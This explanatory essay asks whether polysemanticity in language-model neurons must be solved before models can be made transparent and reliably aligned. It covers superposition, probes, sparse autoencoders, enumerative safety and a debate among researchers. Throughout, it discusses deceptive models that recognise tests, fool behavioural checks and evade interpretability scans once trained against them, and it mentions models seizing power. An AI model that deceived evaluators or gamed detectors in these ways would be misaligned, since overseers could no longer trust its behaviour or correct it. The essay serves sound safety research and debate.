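# Must polysemanticity be solved before language models can be made transparent and reliably aligned?

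## What the question means

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single units in a neural network, usually neurons, to respond to several apparently unrelated things. It matters to people who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody writes these systems line by line. Developers train them on text, which adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but what those numbers do inside the model is an open question. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer it by taking a trained network apart and explaining, in terms a person can follow, how it produces its output.

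Many of them have regarded polysemanticity as a main obstacle to that work. Some people argue that AI safety depends on solving polysemanticity first, because developers cannot rely on a model until they understand its internals, and they cannot understand the internals while neurons mix meanings. Whether this is right depends partly on evidence and partly on what "solve" and "understand" mean, which is hard to discuss without some idea of how language models work.

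### From text to activations

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares the list to a longitude and latitude, except that it locates the word in a space with thousands of dimensions. Related words lie close together in this space, and arithmetic on the lists can be meaningful. For example, subtracting the list for France from the list for Paris and adding the list for Italy gives roughly the list for Rome.

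The list then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, so that the list for "she" can record who "she" is. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer then works on each token's list separately. After the last pair, a multiplication turns the list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probability the model assigns to each token coming next.

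The neurons are in the MLP layers. Each one computes

$$a = f(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at the current token, $w$ is the neuron's list of input weights, $b$ is a constant, and $f$ is a simple function applied to that one number. A common choice for $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron's effect on the rest of the model is to add a second fixed list of weights, multiplied by $a$, back into the residual stream. ("Activation" can also mean the whole list of such numbers that a layer produces.) GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, has 307,200 of these neurons, 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

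So there is no mystery about the arithmetic. The trouble, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* puts it, is that people do not know why the arithmetic results in the behaviour they see, and this makes it hard to certify that a model is safe. (Anthropic is the company that develops Claude.)

### Features, and the hope of reading neurons one by one

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and uses, such as the text being in French or a quotation still being open. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without committing to any, though it was written with one of them in mind, in which a feature is something that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. The paper also assumes, as most of the field does, that a feature corresponds to a direction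 in activation space. If feature $i$ is present with strength $x_i$ and has direction $W_i$, the layer's activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$ over all the features present.

That sum doesn't require a direction to line up with a single neuron, but there was a reason to hope it would. In an MLP layer, $f$ acts on each neuron's number separately, which makes the neurons special directions. The residual stream has no such directions, because rotating it and adjusting the weights to match gives exactly the same model. This doesn't work for the neurons. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors say that such a layer has a privileged basis, which may encourage features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, researchers did find many neurons with a clear job, such as detecting curves.

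If language models were like that throughout, the obvious way to understand one would be to label every neuron, follow the weights between them, and read off what the model computes. In 2021, Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors thought the clearest path forward would need individually interpretable neurons, but they reported limited success in finding them. Studying only the other parts of the model would have left out most of it, because these neurons are in the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

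### Polysemanticity is an observation, superposition an explanation

Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. This neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one feature, so a person who tries to label it has to write a list. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic.

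The best-known explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so individual neurons take part in several features. A layer can have polysemanticity or superposition without the other, so the terms are not interchangeable, though people often use them that way.

A tiny case makes this clear. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 explainer for lay readers, imagines a code in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Every neuron here is polysemantic; neuron 1, for instance, fires for cats and for chairs. But there are only three concepts for three neurons, so there is no superposition, and one can get each concept back exactly. If the three activations are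 $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$, the strength of "cat" is

$$\frac{n_1 + n_2 - n_3}{2}$$

This equals 1 for a cat and 0 for a chair or bread, and it stays correct when several of them are present at once.

If we add a fourth concept, "dog", that makes all three neurons fire, the cat formula returns ½ for a dog. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors call this false reading interference. A cat, a chair and some bread together also produce the same activations as a dog at double strength, so no formula can tell them apart. Representing more concepts than there are neurons, as in this example, is called superposition. It does little harm if the concepts are rare enough that they hardly ever appear together, and the same researchers showed with small artificial networks that training can produce superposition under that condition.

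Polysemanticity can also arise without superposition. For example, if a layer has to multiply two quantities $x$ and $y$, a natural way is to use the identity $4xy = (x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2$, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. Someone who varies $x$ and $y$ separately will see these neurons react to both and may well call them polysemantic, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network has plenty of neurons for it. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons that could be polysemantic.

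A change of coordinates completely fixes the three-concept example but cannot fix the four-concept one, so a method that deals with some polysemantic neurons may have dealt only with the easy ones. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, offered a rival explanation in October 2026. He argued that the field had misread its standard evidence for arbitrary packing and had mostly seen "recursive generalization", in which a neuron begins with one meaning and gains related ones during training. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on his essay, quotes the main passages. His dispute with the field is partly about how many neurons are polysemantic, which depends on what counts as a single meaning.

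### Probes, steering, ablation and circuits

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one chosen property. In the simplest version, they record activations while the model processes texts about cats, average them, and compare new activations with the resulting "cat direction". In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only $k$ neurons at a time and varied $k$ to test whether a property is represented in a single neuron or spread over many. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) stress this limitation in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*.

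Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or removing one. For a day in 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction added to its internal representation of every word. Lee reports that the chatbot brought the bridge into its answers whatever the question was.

Ablation means switching a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, to see how the output changes. Ablating a polysemantic neuron is imprecise because it removes the neuron's contribution to everything it takes part in.

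A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable part of a network's computation. The idea goes back to work on image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert et al., 2020) argued that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in a network's weights. Understanding a circuit depends on understanding its units, because the weight between two neurons explains very little if nobody can say what the neurons stand for.

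### Three things that "solving" can mean

Solving polysemanticity sometimes means giving each neuron a single meaning. This requires changing the model or its training, an approach known as interpretability by design. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors could remove superposition from their toy networks by penalising the total size of the activations during training, but the networks then did their task less well. The researchers expected a large drop in performance in a real language model, at least for a fixed number of neurons.

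Others leave the neurons as they are and look for different units that each have a single meaning. In the three-neuron example, "cat" is such a unit, although no neuron corresponds to it. Under superposition, these units outnumber the neurons and are much harder to find. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. This approach is called post-hoc decomposition because it starts from a model already trained in the normal way.

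In the most demanding sense, solving polysemanticity means producing a complete list of the model's features. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues used "solution to superposition" for any method that lets researchers enumerate every feature, because many of the safety claims people would like to make are universal. For example, "This model will never deliberately deceive its users" covers everything the model might compute, so a list with gaps cannot support it. Even a complete list would include deception features, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception somehow, if only to follow a detective story. Researchers would therefore want to show that those features play no part in certain circuits.

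Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the others. A method might find a million clean units and still miss the one that matters. Even with a label on every neuron, we might not know what the neurons do together. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, worries that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture. The article gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires in combination with a neuron for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world.

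### The argument as four claims

With these terms in place, the argument for solving polysemanticity first comes to this:

1. Reliable alignment requires an understanding of the model's internal computation.
2. Polysemanticity blocks that understanding.
3. Therefore somebody must solve polysemanticity before language models can be transparent and reliably aligned.
4. The solution is either architectural (build or train models differently) or post-hoc (decompose them after training).

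Here, a model is "transparent" if people can state and check the internal causes of its behaviour. It is "reliably aligned" if it does what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test, and if there is evidence that it does.

The case that alignment requires understanding a model's internals is mostly conceptual, and no measurement of neurons could establish it. In a common version, Sawant and Krejčí argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers guide the training, can produce behaviour that looks good without any guarantee about the reasoning behind it. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, describes the benefits of solving interpretability, including the ability to switch off a tendency to cheat and to watch a deployed model for deception in real time. Such tools would be valuable,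 but that does not show that alignment requires them. Audits of real models provide relevant evidence, because they can show which faults investigators catch from behaviour alone and which they find only by looking inside the model.

Theory and toy models can explain how polysemanticity would arise and why it would get in the way. To find out how much of it there is, one has to inspect neurons in trained models. And the word "blocks" needs its own test, because some methods go around the neurons. Probes and steering need a usable direction, and a direction can be usable even if every neuron that contributes to it is polysemantic. (Overlapping directions can mislead a probe too, so this is no free pass.)

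The "therefore" in the argument implies that polysemanticity must be solved first. Even if polysemanticity makes models harder to understand, developers might learn enough for a particular safety purpose without understanding most of the model. The most direct test is a controlled comparison in which one group of investigators gets the decomposed model, another gets simpler tools, and both attempt a task with a known answer. If the decomposed model gives no advantage, how much that counts against the argument depends on what its defender means by a "solution". Someone who means a complete list of features will not accept a test of a partial decomposition as fair.

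The evidence for choosing between architectural and post-hoc solutions comes from attempts at each, and they have different drawbacks. A model trained for clarity may be less capable for the same computing power. A decomposition leaves the original model untouched but may describe it inaccurately. Elhage, Hume and their co-authors also proposed a hybrid, in which developers reduce superposition somewhat during training and decompose what remains. If Cammarata is right about how clean neurons already are, many may need neither treatment, only better interpretation, which is a possibility the fourth claim omits.

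## The argument that alignment requires understanding internal computation

The argument that developers cannot reliably align a model without understanding its internals starts from the concern that tests may not reveal the model's goals. A model that behaves well in every test its developers can think of may be aligned, or it may have goals they would reject and know enough about its situation to recognise a test and work out that bad behaviour would get it retrained. The test results would be the same in either case, so developers can't use them to tell which kind of model they have.

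Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking somebody whether they are a terrorist in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already made the point more strongly in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He wrote that a system that understands its situation can choose outputs that mislead the people inspecting them, including about how intelligent it is.

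### How much a clean test record is worth

Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the model is deceptive, $A$ the hypothesis that it is aligned, and $T$ the test results. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(T \mid A)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(A)}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the developers begin with a 10% probability that the model is deceptive, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a clean record is certain under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 9, however many tests the model passes.

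This depends heavily on the deceptive model never slipping. If it slipped in 1% of tests, independently each time, its chance of passing 500 of them would be $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and a clean record would lower the developers' probability that the model is deceptive from 10% to about 0.07%.

If the original 10% is split into 9% for a careless deceptive model that slips at this rate and 1% for a careful one that never does, then after 500 clean tests the probability of the careless model falls to 0.06%, while that of the careful one rises slightly, to 1.1%. The developers are right to feel much safer, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the careful model, and more testing will not reduce it. How worried they should be depends on the initial 1%, and the argument from identical behaviour gives no basis for choosing that figure.

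A model that isn't pretending can also pass every test and fail later. Yudkowsky points out that developers have to train and test a system at a level where its mistakes are survivable, then hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations unlike any of the tests. For example, no safe test gives a system a real opportunity to overpower its operators. *The Limited Upside of Interpretability* argues instead that the most efficient way to predict how a complex agent will behave in an environment is usually to run it there, and that interpretability is unlikely to improve on this. That seems right for most purposes, but developers can't use this method for situations that are too dangerous to try.

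### Necessary, sufficient or useful

The calculation shows that developers need some observation that would differ between the two kinds of model, but not that it has to come from inside the model. Even an internal observation doesn't have to involve much understanding, since a detector could reliably pick out deceptive models without anyone knowing why it works.

Understanding a model's internals might be necessary for reliable alignment (nobody can align a model reliably without it), sufficient (it would be enough on its own), or merely useful (it improves the odds). People on both sides switch between these claims, and a good objection to one may not apply to the others.

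The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue outright that understanding internal computation is necessary. They say that most work on explaining AI proceeds by divide and conquer and never shows how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know if they want it to be safe. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets a similarly demanding aim for the field, a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. The best-known defenders of interpretability in the AI industry make weaker claims.

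### Enumerative safety

Chris Olah, who started much of this field and co-founded Anthropic, described the most ambitious plan in an informal note. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, wants to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim has the form

$$\text{for every input } x,\ \text{the model does not deliberately lie on } x$$

Machine learning normally measures average performance over a distribution of inputs, which cannot establish that a model will behave well on every input. Even if the model is honest and the tests are representative, 10,000 passes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests could fail 300,000 times.

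Olah suggests that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". In this approach, now known as enumerative safety, researchers list every feature in the model and check that none is dangerous. Such a list might help with inputs that nobody has tested. If a layer has 100 features, each either present or absent, there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$, which is far too many to try. But if researchers understand each feature and can reason about it separately, they need to understand only 100 features to say something about patterns that have never occurred.

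Polysemanticity is most damaging to this version of the argument. If each neuron had one meaning, a list of neurons would be a list of the model's features. Under superposition, one would have to search sets of neurons, or even all directions in activation space. AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie points out in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that this is computationally hopeless without some way to find the right ones. Olah agrees that the plan needs a solution to superposition, and adds that it also needs a way to handle the enormous number of features in a large model. Other AI systems might do much of the labelling, but he expects that they would still need superposition solved first.

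A partial solution is worth surprisingly little here. Suppose a deceptive model has one telltale feature, the researchers' list contains it with probability $c$, and they always recognise it when it is there and never raise a false alarm. A search that finds nothing then has a likelihood ratio of $1 - c$. Starting again from a 10% probability that the model is deceptive:

| Chance that the list contains the telltale feature | Probability of deception after a clean search |
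|---|---|
| 3% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% |

The first row is roughly where the field stood when Amodei wrote. He reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If the telltale feature was as likely to turn up as any other, a clean search of 30 million features would have told Anthropic almost nothing. (That assumption may well be generous, because a feature that is rarely active leaves little data to find it by.)

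Segerie thinks the plan would fail even with a complete list. Finding a feature for guns or deception doesn't show what the model would do with it, since a model needs a deception feature to follow a detective story. Most of the properties that worry people also aren't single features. Situational awareness, for instance, probably consists of ordinary knowledge, such as the date, the place and what the user wants, and a developer couldn't remove any of it without making the model worse. A system can even be deceptive because of how its parts interact when every part is harmless.

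That last objection challenges the basis of enumeration, because checking 100 features instead of $2^{100}$ patterns works only if features can be considered separately. If danger can lie in pairs of features, a model with a billion features has about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs to check, and larger combinations could be dangerous too. Olah hopes that features are organised. Researchers have already found some that form families, such as neurons for a given word in a given language, and he compares a network to a large database, which a person can understand without reading every entry because the entries have a structure. He would also want to study how features connect into circuits. Segerie sees this as the same plan stated in terms of circuits. Olah's approach seems like a real improvement on a bare list, but it is a much bigger job than listing features.

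Segerie also quotes a difficulty raised by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher sympathetic to interpretability. A misaligned model may not be thinking about deception while researchers examine it. A robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for seizing it, yet might do so if the opportunity came. The aligned and misaligned models could then have similar activations, as well as the same behaviour, on every tested input, so the likelihood ratio from looking inside would also be close to 1. A complete account of the model's weights should still reveal the difference, since the weights determine how it would act if it had the opportunity. This is a reason to seek the most demanding kind of understanding, which less demanding methods that monitor activations don't provide.

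In the discussion under Segerie's post, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected to this style of reasoning. He said that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that interpretability is worth pursuing because it is the most promising route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Segerie answered that this argument would justify any research at all. They were partly addressing different questions, since Ngo was defending interpretability as science and Segerie was criticizing it as a safety plan. In his own reply, Hubinger said he thinks interpretability is likely to be necessary for building good safety evaluations, and that the other ways of detecting and discouraging deception are even harder.

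Segerie has since moved some way towards his critics. In a later review of his post, he wrote that sparse autoencoders and methods that work with directions in activation space had made him think progress was more feasible, though he stood by his view of what the community should prioritise. Olah calls enumeration vague and highly speculative, with a significant chance of failure. He claims that it would contribute greatly to safety if it succeeded, but he does not claim that nothing else could.

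### Amodei's scan

Amodei has a less complete goal, which he wants to reach sooner. In the long run, he wants a "brain scan" for models, a checkup that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around a model's safeguards. He expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

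The word "most" makes this target very different from Olah's universal claim. A scan that finds most problems would still help a developer who has other safeguards, and Amodei says that progress is not all or nothing. He thinks that dealing with the risks of misalignment will require seeing inside models much more clearly than anyone could in 2025, but he says in a footnote that he does not mean interpretability is the only way to reduce risk.

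Superposition is central to his account of why the work has been slow. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, he writes, they could interpret some neurons immediately, but the great majority mixed many different words and concepts. This blocked progress until sparse autoencoders offered a way to separate the concepts. His scan needs only the concepts that matter for the problems on its list, which could be a small fraction of a billion. It may therefore not need superposition solved completely, if researchers have some way of finding those concepts.

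How Anthropic uses the scan matters as much as how good it is. Amodei compares interpretability to a test set, data that researchers hold back from training so that they can test the model fairly. Suppose a scan raises an alarm for 80% of deceptive models and 5% of aligned ones. If the initial probability of deception is 10%, an alarm raises it to 64% and a clean scan lowers it to 2.3%. If the developers then train the model to avoid alarms, they may make it less deceptive or just make its deception harder to detect. In the worst case, the alarm rate for deceptive models also falls to 5%, and a clean scan no longer lowers the probability of deception.

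Yudkowsky makes the same point in *AGI Ruin*, where he argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He gives this as one reason interpretability will not save anyone. Amodei considers it good practice to hesitate before training on interpretability results at all, and to avoid letting them guide too many changes in a single production run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training. This restraint would preserve some of the scan's value, but a developer who finds a problem could not simply keep adjusting the model until the scan comes back clean.

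### Yudkowsky's view that understanding would not be enough

Yudkowsky can seem like the strongest advocate of interpretability because he has so little faith in the alternatives. He says that researchers have no general way to put a particular inner property into a system or verify that it is there, and that they can work directly only on observable behaviour. He also complains that graphs of a model's attention don't help anyone tell whether it was planning to kill people. This suggests that somebody would need to understand a powerful system's internals before trusting it.

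Yudkowsky doesn't think that understanding a model's internal computation would be enough to align it, or even that it would help much. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a common hope of finding the circuits responsible for dishonesty and other bad behaviour and redesigning them. Yudkowsky replies, in effect, that if researchers learned a moderately powerful system was planning to kill them, they still wouldn't know how to build a more powerful one that wasn't. He adds that if the company that made the discovery refused to run the system, a competitor might run its own.

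Amodei partly answers the worry about competitors. He doubts that companies would slow down for safety as things stood in 2025, but thinks that truly compelling evidence of danger might make it possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence. But evidence from interpretability may not persuade people. It would be much harder to convince a government with a direction in activation space that researchers have labelled "plans to deceive" than with a recording of a model doing something terrible.

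Yudkowsky also expects the contents of a powerful model to be too alien to translate into human thought, even if researchers could access them. Solving polysemanticity would then help little, because a unit could have exactly one meaning that no person can grasp. He offers little evidence for this prediction about future systems. The features that Amodei describes in Claude 3 Sonnet include the concept of hedging or hesitating and the concept of music genres that express discontent, which are subtle but hardly alien. But researchers are bound to notice the features they can understand, so these examples don't show what proportion of the model's features are understandable.

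Some pessimists go further and argue that finding deception inside a network could be impossible in principle, because a network can in theory hide a computation as securely as a cipher hides a message. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that such networks exist mathematically, but argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce them because it has to find a network by small adjustments. Yudkowsky's conclusions also depend on how hard alignment turns out to be, which Lawfare's review of his later book with Nate Soares lists among the questions they do not settle.

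### Whether understanding has to mean mechanisms

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott reject the necessity claim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), writing, "We do not need mechanistic understanding to make progress on safety." They regard large models as complex systems whose overall behaviour is hard to derive from the parts, like the brain or the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking individual molecules.

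They also argue that any explanation short enough to be useful must leave out a great deal. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the model could presumably be far smaller. What the explanation leaves out will tend to be the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

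This is a strong argument against a short description of everything a model does, but it has less force against a short answer to a particular question. "Is this model trying to mislead its user?" has a one-word answer, however long the computation needed to reach it. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a model's reasoning must follow a process humans can grasp, but Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. Researchers have to find out whether this holds for a given behaviour of a given model by trying to extract the explanation.

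Hendrycks and Hiscott are unimpressed by the attempts so far. They cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, researchers identified a group of units that seemed to carry out a specific task, but those units did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The researchers had at best a partial explanation, even of the narrow behaviour they had chosen.

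Hendrycks and Hiscott instead propose representation engineering, which starts from a property such as honesty and looks for the pattern of activity across many neurons that goes with it. Researchers can then probe for the pattern or steer with it. This approach still looks inside the model, but Hendrycks and Hiscott deny that anyone has to understand the model neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit. Polysemanticity is much less of an obstacle to their approach, which needs only a pattern that works for probing or steering.

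Olah objects to working in this order because it is easy to find what one is looking for. In his example, a network that recognises dogs has a dog-head detector at one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes at the layer before. A linear probe trained on the earlier layer will find a convincing "dog head" direction, because the parts together predict dog heads very well, even though the network has not yet combined them. A probe for deception might go wrong in the same way. It could learn to respond to things that usually accompany deception, such as a representation of what the user falsely believes, and then flag the model for correcting a user's mistake.

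The disagreement is therefore about what sort of error a safety method can tolerate. A probe that is right most of the time may be good enough to flag cases for closer inspection, and its designers can measure its accuracy on examples where they know the answer. But Olah's example is a serious problem for developers who want to conclude that a model *never* deceives anyone, because the cases where the probe fails to track the property it is meant to detect may be the ones nobody thought to include in the tests.

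A broader sceptical view is that AI is an engineering discipline that advances through results and can leave understanding for later. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* grants that waiting may be reasonable for any one researcher, but notes that this researcher should hope someone else is trying to understand AI now.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, doubts that anyone will ever fully interpret large neural networks. If he is right and reliable alignment requires full understanding, then nobody can reliably align such models. Bengio has proposed a different route to safety, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own, and that could estimate how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm.

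The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, distinguishes having an explanation from having one that people can read, which most of this debate conflates. Its researchers look for formal, mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour that computers would find and use. One proposed application is to explain a model's good behaviour in training, then check whether the same explanation accounts for each action the model takes once deployed. If it doesn't, the system raises an alarm, even if no human could identify the new reason for the action.

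This would avoid the argument from size, because the explanation could be as large as the model. It would also remove the need for units with a single human meaning, though the explanation would still have to account for interference between overlapping features. But nobody knows how to find such explanations for large language models. If somebody did, developers could have the safety benefit of mechanistic understanding without any person understanding the model, so the model would not be transparent in any ordinary sense.

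### Interpretability as one layer of defence

Neel Nanda (2025) explains in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* why he no longer believes that interpretability is the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He finds the argument from identical behaviour simple and compelling, since a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, and faking its internal processes looks much harder. But he objects that people see the deep flaws in behavioural tests and then assume that interpretability has no equally deep flaws.

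Nanda lists superposition among the flaws, along with the errors that even the best tools introduce. He stresses that these would prevent confident conclusions even if models were not trying to hide anything. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable for superintelligent systems, and suggests a standard of perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He makes an exception for breakthroughs that large numbers of AI researchers might produce, which he feels unable to predict. He originally framed the essay as a reply to Amodei, but corrected it after noticing that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path.

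Nanda also worries about completeness. In the same essay, he asks how anyone could show that a model has no deceptive circuit, and whether understanding 90% of it, or even 99.99%, would be enough. A commenter suggested that if researchers understand 99.9% of a model, they can run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. This would replace a safety problem with a loss of performance, which is much less serious. But another participant in the discussion estimated that existing explanations cover only about 20 to 50% of the small parts of a model they try to explain. Another objection was that a reconstruction can carry information its makers haven't noticed, for instance in the exact strengths of the features, so the part researchers run might still contain a good deal that nobody understands.

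Nanda puts more weight than most advocates of interpretability on clever tests from the outside. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before answering, or edit it so that the model proceeds as if it had concluded it was not being tested. They can put the same question to many copies that cannot coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or set up a situation that tempts a model to reveal its intentions. All of these are attempts to make the careful deceptive model behave differently from the aligned one, so that the likelihood ratio in the earlier calculation is no longer 1. They might fail against a sufficiently capable model. But the identical-behaviour argument depends on their failing, and whether they do is an empirical question whose answer may differ for each generation of models.

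Some researchers would go further and stop trying to establish whether a model is aligned. Work on AI control, which several commenters favoured, aims to prevent even a deceptive model from doing serious harm. If it succeeded, developers could use models safely without understanding them. But they would not have shown that the models were reliably aligned, so control is better seen as a way to do without that assurance than as a counterexample to the claim that alignment requires understanding internal computation.

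Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. How much it adds depends on whether the layers fail together. If behavioural tests and a scan of the internals each miss 20% of deceptive models, together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if they miss the same models. The best reason to expect some independence is the one behind the original argument, that training pushes a model to *look* good but puts less pressure on how it works inside. Amodei wants to keep interpretability out of training for the same reason.

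Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains that his team at Google DeepMind has since turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can check against concrete safety goals. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that researchers who have to beat simpler methods at every step will drop work that produces understanding in favor of whatever wins. The objection has some force if understanding will eventually be necessary. If understanding is merely useful, it makes sense to drop the parts that don't help.

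When interpretability is one of several layers of defence, the importance of polysemanticity depends on how many cases it causes that layer to miss. Introducing an interview with Nanda, Rob Wiblin suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, should help people muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps. That gives an 81% chance of catching a given telltale concept on one occasion, which would reduce a 10% probability of deception to about 2% if the search found nothing. Monitoring the model on many more occasions raises the chance of a catch towards 90%, because it makes up for the times when the method misses a concept it can detect. The chance can't exceed 90%, because the method never detects the remaining tenth of the concepts. If it misses them because nobody has managed to separate them from the other things their neurons do, more monitoring with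 the same tool won't find them, and the developer has to hope that another layer does.

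## Theory and toy models of why neurons carry several meanings

The reason training mixes several meanings in one neuron affects how hard they would be to separate and what the model would lose if they were separated. That reason is hard to find in a real language model because nobody has a list of the model's true features to check an explanation against. *Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues, therefore studies tiny networks trained on data whose features the researchers chose.

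### The network and its task

The network receives a list of $n$ numbers, squeezes it into a shorter list of $m$ numbers, and tries to recover the original. Each number $x_i$ stands for one feature. It is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The whole network is

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b) = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

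Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of constants called biases. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. An error on a feature of importance 1 costs ten times as much as the same error on a feature of importance 0.1.

Written out for a single feature, the network's output is

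$$x'_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the signal. The sum is interference, which is zero only if feature $i$'s direction is perpendicular to the directions of all other active features.

Without the ReLU, a network with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions gives the five most important features perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest, regardless of sparsity. The interference from storing a sixth would outweigh the benefit. With the ReLU, the network still behaves this way when every feature is always active. As features become rarer, it starts to store more than five, at first by making the less important ones share dimensions and eventually by making all of them share.

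The ReLU makes such a difference because it turns negative numbers into zero, which is the correct output for an inactive feature. So when only one feature is active, negative interference with the others causes no error. When features are very sparse, nearly every input with any active features has only one, so the network can overlap many feature directions with little error.

### From dropping a feature to packing it

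The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through a version where each feature is 0 or 1 and is active with probability $p$. Storing both fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the network outputs 0 for each. That happens with probability $p^2$ and produces two errors, for an average of $2p^2$ errors. Dropping one feature produces an average of $p$ errors, so storing both is better whenever $p$ is below ½.

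Now give the first feature importance 1 and the second importance $I$. Dropping the second costs $Ip$, dropping the first costs $p$, and sharing costs $(1+I)p^2$. If each feature is active 1% of the time, sharing wins for any $I$ between about 0.01 and 99. Just below that range the best network ignores the second feature completely, and just above its lower end it stores the second feature at full strength. (The exact boundary depends on details such as whether the network may guess the average value of a feature it drops.)

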